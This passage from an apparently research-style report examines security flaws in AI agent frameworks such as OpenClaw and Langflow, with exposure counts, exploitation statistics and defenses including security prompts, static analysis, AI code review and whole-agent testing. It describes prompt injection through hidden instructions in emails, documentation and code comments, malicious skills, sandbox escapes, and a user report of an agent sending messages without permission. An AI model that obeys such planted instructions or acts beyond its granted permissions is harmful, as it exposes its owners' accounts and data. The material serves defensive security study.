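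Outsiders can reach an exposed installation, but they cannot necessarily control it. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that most of the installations it found still required a token, but Kaspersky describes a scan in late January that found nearly a thousand with no authentication. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly got into exposed installations and found service keys, Slack accounts and months of chat history. He could also send messages as the owner and run commands with administrator rights. MITRE, describing what appears to be the same case, says these rights applied inside the container.

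SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% of the installations it observed as vulnerable to remote code execution. Securonix puts the number of vulnerable installations at 15,200. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused a breach.

Exposure counts can also miss people at risk. CVE-2026-25253 worked against gateways that no scan could detect. CyberDesserts points out that an owner who blocks internet access to the gateway is no longer counted, but the agent keeps all its permissions and installed skills.

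### Attacks and users' reports

Attackers were already looking for OpenClaw gateways in January 2026, when Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy that imitated one. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones ignored the model, connected directly to the gateway and tried to get past its authentication. This supports the view that attackers care about the framework's code, though a decoy can't show how often they succeed against real owners.

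The evidence for Langflow, the visual editor for designing agents, is stronger. In March 2026, attackers began using a critical Langflow flaw within 20 hours of the flaw's publication, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. The security company Sysdig recorded the attempts on its decoys. A week later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That catalogue contained no OpenClaw flaws even after OpenClaw had 680 CVE numbers.

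MITRE draws a similar distinction for OpenClaw, listing most of the attack techniques as "demonstrated", which includes tests by researchers, and only a few as "realized" in actual attacks. The realized ones include malicious skills and the use of an agent's tools to send data out. Escaping the sandbox and changing the agent's settings were only demonstrated.

Owners' accounts give a broader picture but are harder to verify. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analyzes 162 Reddit posts that describe a concrete security concern, found among more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026, along with 180 GitHub issues. It sorts the problems into standard weakness classes. Of the 521 weaknesses, 35% concerned access, 18% information exposure and 17% injection.

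One user said that after they connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another said an agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text model providers charge for) in six hours. Neither report involves an attacker. The unwanted messages could have come from a flaw, a misunderstanding by the model, or settings the user did not understand.

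Akhond and colleagues warn that the weaknesses they counted are not necessarily exploitable. Some posts also repeat news about exposed gateways instead of describing the writer's own experience. The study shows what kinds of problem worry owners, but not how many owners have suffered harm.

### Few published flaws lead to attacks

A critic could accept that framework flaws are dangerous but doubt that attackers often exploit them. Expel found evidence of exploitation for only 4.2% (about 53) of the more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs it tracks. It lists such evidence for 3 of 102 OpenClaw CVEs and 6 of 121 Langflow CVEs.

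Even these figures probably overstate the number of real attacks, because Expel's evidence includes demonstrations by researchers and forecasts of how likely an attack is in the next 30 days. For one OpenClaw flaw, Expel's "exploitation confirmation" is a news headline about what the flaw would enable. The counts for each product are also doubtful. Nine of the ten products have exactly three flaws with evidence, which is also the number Expel chose to profile for each, so the table may reflect that choice.

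A low percentage can still mean many dangerous flaws if the total is large. At 3%, a framework with 30 flaws would have about one that attackers could be using, and a framework with 600 would have 18. But harm doesn't grow in proportion to the total. It depends more on the severity of the worst flaws and the speed of updates. An attacker with one reliable way in gains little from 17 more, and an owner who installs updates promptly may avoid them all.

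Attacks on personal agents may also go unnoticed. A company might have staff who watch for intruders, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home probably doesn't. One of the Reddit users complained that without an audit log, "you won't know what happened". The lack of confirmed attacks is therefore weak evidence that none took place, though it isn't evidence that any did.

Attackers may also have ignored most of OpenClaw's flaws because it was easier to publish a malicious skill or look for a gateway with no password. If so, fixing the code would do little to protect owners until somebody also blocked those easier attacks. Once those were blocked, attackers would have more reason to exploit any flaws left unfixed.

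The evidence therefore supports premise 5 well as a claim about what flaws make possible. Langflow shows that attackers do use flaws in agent frameworks, sometimes within a day. For OpenClaw, the best-documented harm to owners came from malicious skills, most of which would have worked even if the framework's code had contained no mistakes.

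## Which checks and limits reduce the risk

AI can solve part of the problem that the five premises describe, because the models that write flawed code can also avoid, find and repair flaws. Better instructions can lower the number of flaws per line, and scanners and AI reviewers can lower the share that reaches release. The framework's design determines how much harm the remaining flaws can do.

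### Security instructions

A developer can put security instructions in the system prompt, the text a model reads before each request, but general advice does little to prevent flaws. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, even naming the exact kind of flaw to avoid helped only slightly.

Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, automated the writing of these instructions:

1. A model writes ordinary programming requests that don't mention attacks. The researchers keep those that lead the model under test to write code that Semgrep flags.
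2. A model rewords the requests repeatedly, favoring versions that still produce flawed code. This turned 250 requests into 80,000.
3. A search program tries different system prompts on these requests. After each round, a model reads Semgrep's findings and proposes better instructions.

The researchers then tested the instructions on 250 other requests. Without the instructions, the models wrote flawed code 23% of the time on average, even when they were asked for secure code and told which weaknesses to avoid. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, since the researchers had picked requests that tend to cause flaws. The instructions reduced the rate of flawed code by up to 48%, and the models passed about as many tests as before.

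The instructions also helped with 203 requests that real developers had given to coding agents, taken from the SWE-chat data. The share of results that both passed their tests and had no Semgrep findings rose by up to 13.5%.

Semgrep both guided the search and measured the result, so some of the gain may come from code that avoids Semgrep's patterns without being safer. Two classes of weakness, code injection and missing authentication, showed no such improvement. Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file may not capture. This gap is serious for an agent framework, because many of OpenClaw's flaws were missing or faulty checks on who was making a request.

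The method is cheap, but it costs more than the $150 per model that the researchers report. They say it needs 50 million tokens, which would cost $750 at their own price of $15 per million. Instructions that work for one model may not work for another, so developers might have to pay again when they switch models. The tests covered only new Python code written in response to a single request.

Project-specific instructions may help more. In the medical records example from Yu and colleagues, models did far better with the actual permission rule than with general security advice. An instruction file for OpenClaw could tell agents to identify senders by permanent account number and never by name. But someone has to know the rule to write it down, and the developers of the Telegram adapter wanted usernames to work.

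### Static analysis

Standard scanning tools miss most of OpenClaw's flaws because their rules are designed for ordinary web applications. Zhang and colleagues wrote additional rules for agent actions, such as loading skills and saving text to memory. They based the rules on 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April 2026, then tested them once on 217 later ones.

| Tool | Flaws flagged with standard rules | Flaws flagged with the agent rules added |
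|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

These percentages measure recall, the share of known flaws that a tool flags. Recall does not account for false alarms, so a tool that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall but be useless. Precision is the share of a tool's warnings that are correct.

On OpenClaw's code as it stood in June, Semgrep gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL gave 3,756. The researchers inspected 25 warnings from each tool and judged three in each sample to be correct, an estimated precision of 12%. At that rate, about 420 of Semgrep's warnings would be correct and more than 3,000 would be false alarms. Checking all of Semgrep's warnings at five minutes each would take one person about seven weeks.

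The true precision may be even lower. The researchers spread their sample across the rules, and none of the sampled warnings from the rules that produced the most warnings were correct. They also counted a warning as correct if the code matched the rule's pattern, even if no one could exploit the code.

The recall figures are also generous, because a tool got credit for a flaw if it gave any warning in a file that the programmers later changed to fix that flaw, even if the warning concerned something else. Rules that produce many warnings will sometimes get credit by luck.

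The new rules worked best for flaws with a recognizable form, such as code that follows a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, to a file outside the permitted folder. Semgrep flagged none of the 15 advisories of this kind with its standard rules and 13 with the new ones. But it flagged only 6 of 16 incomplete denylists, and CodeQL flagged 8, because a missing entry can't be detected without knowing what the list should contain.

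All six correct warnings came from narrow rules. A project could run those on every change and save the broad rules for an occasional audit. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also make recall lower than the table shows.

### AI review of each change

An AI reviewer can consider what a change is supposed to do, which a pattern-matching rule cannot. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI review on 265 real changes from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Of these changes, 258 had introduced a vulnerability and seven had tried but failed to fix one. For most cases, the researchers confirmed when the flaw was present by using a test that triggered it after the change, but not before the change or after the later fix.

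Each agent received the change, its commit message and the rest of the project, but no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if it explained what caused the vulnerability.

| Model | Flaws found (of 265) | Recall | Average cost per change | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
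| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The differences among the top four models are small enough to be due to chance, but progress has been fast. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

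At these prices, a project can afford to review every change. Reviewing 6,600 changes, the number of commits Steinberger made in January, would cost about $2,900 with Opus 5.5 and $21,000 with Grok 4.6.

A second AI reviewer helps much less than its recall suggests, because some flaws are hard for all the models. If the top four models' misses were independent, about one flaw would be expected to get past all four. Instead, 24 did, and adding the other four models only reduced this to 23.

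In 68% of the cases where an agent missed a flaw, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program might already have freed. All eight agents reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT agents described a logic error. A wrong diagnosis could still help a programmer who reads the surrounding code. But if another agent repairs whatever the reviewing agent reports and nobody reads the result, the real flaw may survive.

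Yang and colleagues also tested two tools that guide a model through a security review. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because more of its reviews reported nothing, and cost about five times as much as an ordinary review. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the changes it finished reviewing, at about ten times the cost of an ordinary review. It also produced more findings for someone to check.

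The study could not measure precision, because every change contained a known flaw and the researchers did not check whether the agents' other findings were correct. The agents also reviewed repaired versions of the changes, and the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, never ruled that the original flaw was still present. The agents may still have reported it, because the judge rejected reports of a flaw that was no longer there. Most reports on the repaired versions named some problem in the affected files, and nobody knows how many of those problems were real.

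Recall might be lower for agent frameworks than for the nine projects in the study, which are all written in C, C++ or Rust. Many vulnerabilities in those languages are memory errors, and the agents found nearly three in four of those. They found only about half of the logic errors, the category that includes most missing permission checks. They also did worse when the cause was spread across several files, as it was in CVE-2026-25253. The largest changes in the study had 2,000 lines, while the change Steinberger was merging on the day of his interview had 15,000.

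### Testing a whole agent

A reviewer who sees one change at a time can miss a flaw that depends on how several parts of a framework work together. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLens, which examines the whole agent before release.

It first maps the agent's components and the connections between them. It then marks possible weaknesses on the map, along with safeguards that might block an attack. It finds the weaknesses by scanning the code and searching public reports about similar software. Next, it looks for routes from outside input, such as a message or a file, to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. Finally, it runs the agent in a test environment and tries each route over several turns of conversation. It reports a vulnerability only if something forbidden happens during the test.

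Lv and colleagues tried it on five popular coding agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model:

| Agent | Lines of code | Routes tried | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | | 70 | 44 |

An audit took about 40 minutes on average. About 63% of the routes led to a confirmed vulnerability, so a developer would spend far less time on false alarms than with the static rules for OpenClaw. Of the 44 vulnerabilities, 12 have received CVE numbers.

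The researchers also tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in an OpenClaw version from March. It found 15, with no false alarms. Opus 4.6 working alone found none in one attempt and two in each of the other two. The model may have seen the published vulnerabilities in training, but AgentLens used the same model, so that can't easily explain the difference. Most of the improvement must have come from the map and the tests.

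The 75% recall on OpenClaw may not apply to its flaws in general, because the sample had only 20 vulnerabilities and the researchers chose ones with clear consequences that they could reproduce on Linux. For the five coding agents, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities AgentLens missed.

In about half of the 12 cases with CVE numbers, the model follows instructions hidden in outside text, such as a project's documentation or a comment in its code. OpenClaw's maintainers would probably close many such reports, since they don't count prompt injection by itself as a vulnerability. Fixing these problems may require a change in design, because the agent has to read the text to do its job.

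Attackers can use similar tools. Because most agent frameworks publish their code, a developer who skips a 40-minute audit leaves it to strangers.

### One shared check and a small trusted core

A shared function for identifying senders and verifying webhooks would let OpenClaw's developers fix a flaw in these checks once for every channel adapter. In the February set, at least 23 of the 190 advisories (12%) concerned these checks, 13 about display names and 10 about webhooks.

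Suwansathit and colleagues argue that fixing each layer separately leaves OpenClaw open to attacks that combine several layers. Some of OpenClaw's repairs have gone beyond a single layer. For example, OpenClaw no longer stores messages between agent sessions as if the owner had typed them. That practice let anyone who influenced one agent give orders to others with the owner's authority.

The fix labeled such messages by source: an outside user, another session or OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw now adds a short note for the model before messages from other sessions, and it leaves those messages out when it builds the agent's memory from a session. Leaving them out is the stronger protection because ordinary code enforces it, whereas the model can ignore a note.

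Another repair separated the power to run commands from the power to change the rules about them, which the gateway had previously granted together.

A framework could apply this principle by putting every security decision in a small trusted core. The rest of the framework could not run a command, read a file or use a password unless the core allowed it. Suppose the core had 5,000 of the framework's 500,000 lines. Someone who could carefully read 200 lines an hour would need 25 hours for the core and 2,500 for the whole framework. Developers could keep vibe-coding the other 99% while a person read each change to the core.

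This works only if the rest of the framework cannot bypass the core. In OpenClaw, every part runs with the owner's full rights, so a faulty adapter could run a command without approval. The core would have to be a separate program that alone holds the passwords and the right to run commands. Even then, it could enforce only the rules its developers had thought of, and it would need trustworthy information about who sent each request.

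Adding the core to a finished framework would take a lot of work, since every adapter and tool would have to change. No study has compared an agent framework with and without such a core, so its effect on the number or severity of flaws is unknown.

### A separate machine and separate accounts

Owners can limit the damage without waiting for better code. They can run the agent on a spare computer or a rented server and give it its own email and chat accounts. The table shows what each step protects.

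| Limit | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on the owner's computer | Files outside the permitted folders | Everything on the computer, if a flaw or a setting lets the agent out |
| Separate computer | The owner's files and saved passwords | Every account the agent can use, and possibly other devices on the same network |
| Separate email and chat accounts | The owner's main accounts | Anything people send to the agent's accounts |
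| Access keys with few permissions and a spending limit | Services and money beyond those limits | Whatever the keys still allow |

In the earlier example, the owner could forward the electricity bill to the agent's own mailbox instead of giving it access to the downloads folder. If the bill contained hidden instructions, the agent might report a false total or send unwanted messages from its own account. But even if the framework had an undiscovered flaw, the agent could not read the owner's tax records, because they would not be on that machine.

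A separate machine is safer than a sandbox setting in the framework. OpenClaw, for example, originally passed unsafe sandbox settings straight to Docker. Suwansathit and colleagues also describe an advisory about a remote view of the sandbox's screen. The view had no password, so anyone who could reach it over the network could control what was inside the sandbox.

Separation also helps protect the page that owners use to control the agent. After CVE-2026-25253, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* recommended opening that page in its own browser profile. The owner's everyday profile would then normally contain no saved token that a malicious link opened there could steal.

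Keeping an agent away from its owner's main accounts makes it less convenient. An agent that can't see the owner's calendar can't rearrange it, and people use personal agents largely because the agents can reach everything. Many owners will probably reconnect their main accounts, one at a time, until little separation is left.

### How good AI-assisted fixes are

In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested how well models repair flaws in their own code. Four Claude models each wrote 26 short Python programs, and another AI model checked the programs and reported their flaws. The original model then tried to repair its programs using that report and advice about the weaknesses. Each model did the whole exercise ten times with results from two static analysis tools added at the repair step, and ten times without them.

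| Model | Findings per program before repair | After repair, without scanner results | After repair, with scanner results | Repairs that added a new kind of finding, with scanner results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 17.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 21.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 15.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 18.1% |

Repairs made without the scanner results removed 42% of the findings on average, and repairs made with them removed 57%. Part of the difference may be artificial, because the same scanners supplied the warnings and counted the ones that remained. Surikov did not measure whether the repaired programs still worked, and a repair can remove a warning by deleting the feature that triggered it.

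Depending on the model and method, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a kind of finding that the code did not have before. A project that lets an agent repair flaws should therefore scan the code again, and preferably have someone read the change.

Developers already use AI for security fixes. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories that cited at least one commit crediting an AI tool. From July to September 2026, 6.4% to 9.9% of the advisories published each month cited commits with traces of AI use, up from about 1% in 2025. About half of these advisories concerned high-severity or critical flaws, much like other advisories from the same months. The study did not examine whether the fixes were good, and some of the cited commits may have been tests or release notes.

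### Getting fixes to users

A fix protects only the people who install it. Programmers often learn about fixes through Dependabot, a GitHub service that warns them when their project uses a package with a known flaw. Dependabot relies on advisories that GitHub has reviewed, and since May 2026 those reviews have fallen behind. For advisories that projects publish on GitHub themselves, Segal and colleagues found a median wait for review of 0.4 days between July 2022 and August 2025. For more recent advisories, the median was about six days. Advisories whose fixes credited AI waited about as long as the others, so any time AI saved in writing a fix could be lost while the advisory waited for review.

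Other tools look for CVE numbers, which many OpenClaw advisories lacked at first. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) advises companies to watch other sources too, and to limit what agents can do and log what they do instead of waiting for a published flaw.

Outside organizations have filled some of the gaps. For example, VulnCheck supplied the record in GCVE's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026), which describes an OpenClaw flaw that could leak information through small differences in response time. The record links to OpenClaw's advisory, so tools that search by CVE number can now find the advisory.

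Neither kind of alert is likely to reach someone who installed OpenClaw at home and forgot about it. Automatic updates would help, but an update that removes a feature can break the owner's setup, as happened to some Telegram users when username matching ended. An owner whose setup broke this way may put off the next update.

The University of Toronto told users affected by CVE-2026-25253 to install version 2026.1.29 or later, and to replace their tokens and passwords if they had visited untrusted sites with the old version. The update stops new thefts but doesn't cancel tokens already stolen. The university also recommended checking the logs for commands and settings changes that the owner had not made.

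### What OpenClaw's maintainers changed

Steinberger writes in the OpenClaw post that the project used to treat each security report as an emergency. He says that was annoying five times a year, but "fifteen times a day breaks the process". The maintainers also judged many reports invalid, especially those labeled critical.

OpenClaw's SECURITY.md file lists what the project promises to protect. Steinberger describes it as a way to sort security reports, "not a magical sandbox". Maintainers can now check whether a report describes a broken promise or intended behavior. This leaves them more time for real flaws, but it doesn't make the documented behavior any safer.

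A February copy of the file names Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher who had got into exposed installations, as the person in charge of security. OpenClaw had no money to reward people who reported flaws. AI had made reports easy to produce, and people had to check them. OpenClaw gave low priority to reports that lacked a demonstrated impact or advice on a fix, citing the volume of AI-generated scanner findings.

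According to OpenClaw's *Incident response*, the project also watches for warnings from CodeQL, Dependabot and a tool that looks for leaked passwords. The maintainers then work out which version and promise a problem affects, reproduce it, write a fix and add a test to stop it returning. They aim to release fixes for high and critical flaws "as fast as practical", while fixes for lesser flaws wait for the next normal release.

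The tests are particularly useful in a project where coding agents write most of the code. If an agent later brings back username matching in the Telegram adapter, a test will fail. But a test for one adapter won't catch the same mistake in a new one.

Josh Lehman told GitHub that some people had several hundred pull requests open at once, produced by automated systems that searched the project for issues. The maintainers looked for good ideas among them and often rewrote the code themselves. Rewriting the code gives the project more control over what it accepts, but a person may not have read the final version.

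### Guidance and law

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the government's Software Security Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for companies that sell software. It asks them to follow an established method of secure development, test software and updates before release, keep track of third-party components, and publish a way to report vulnerabilities. The code of practice applies whether a person or an AI wrote the software, so a company could use coding agents and still follow it, but would need a working process for testing what they produce.

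The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets binding rules for software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, use secure default settings, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

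A manufacturer has the same duties under the Act whether a person or an AI wrote the code, even if nobody read the change. The requirement for secure defaults could matter a great deal for agents. A company that sold a personal agent that ran every command without asking by default would have to justify that setting in light of the risks.

The Act gives open-source projects lighter duties or none. It does not cover free software developed and shared outside commercial activity, and individual contributors are not responsible for products that others build from their code. An organization, such as a foundation, that provides lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use counts as a "steward". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face fines.

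A company that builds a commercial product on an open-source agent framework bears the main responsibility. It must take care that the components it includes do not make its product insecure, and report any vulnerability it finds in them to their maintainers. This could be a lot of work for a framework that changes by thousands of commits a month. A person who downloads the free version and runs it at home has no such company to rely on.
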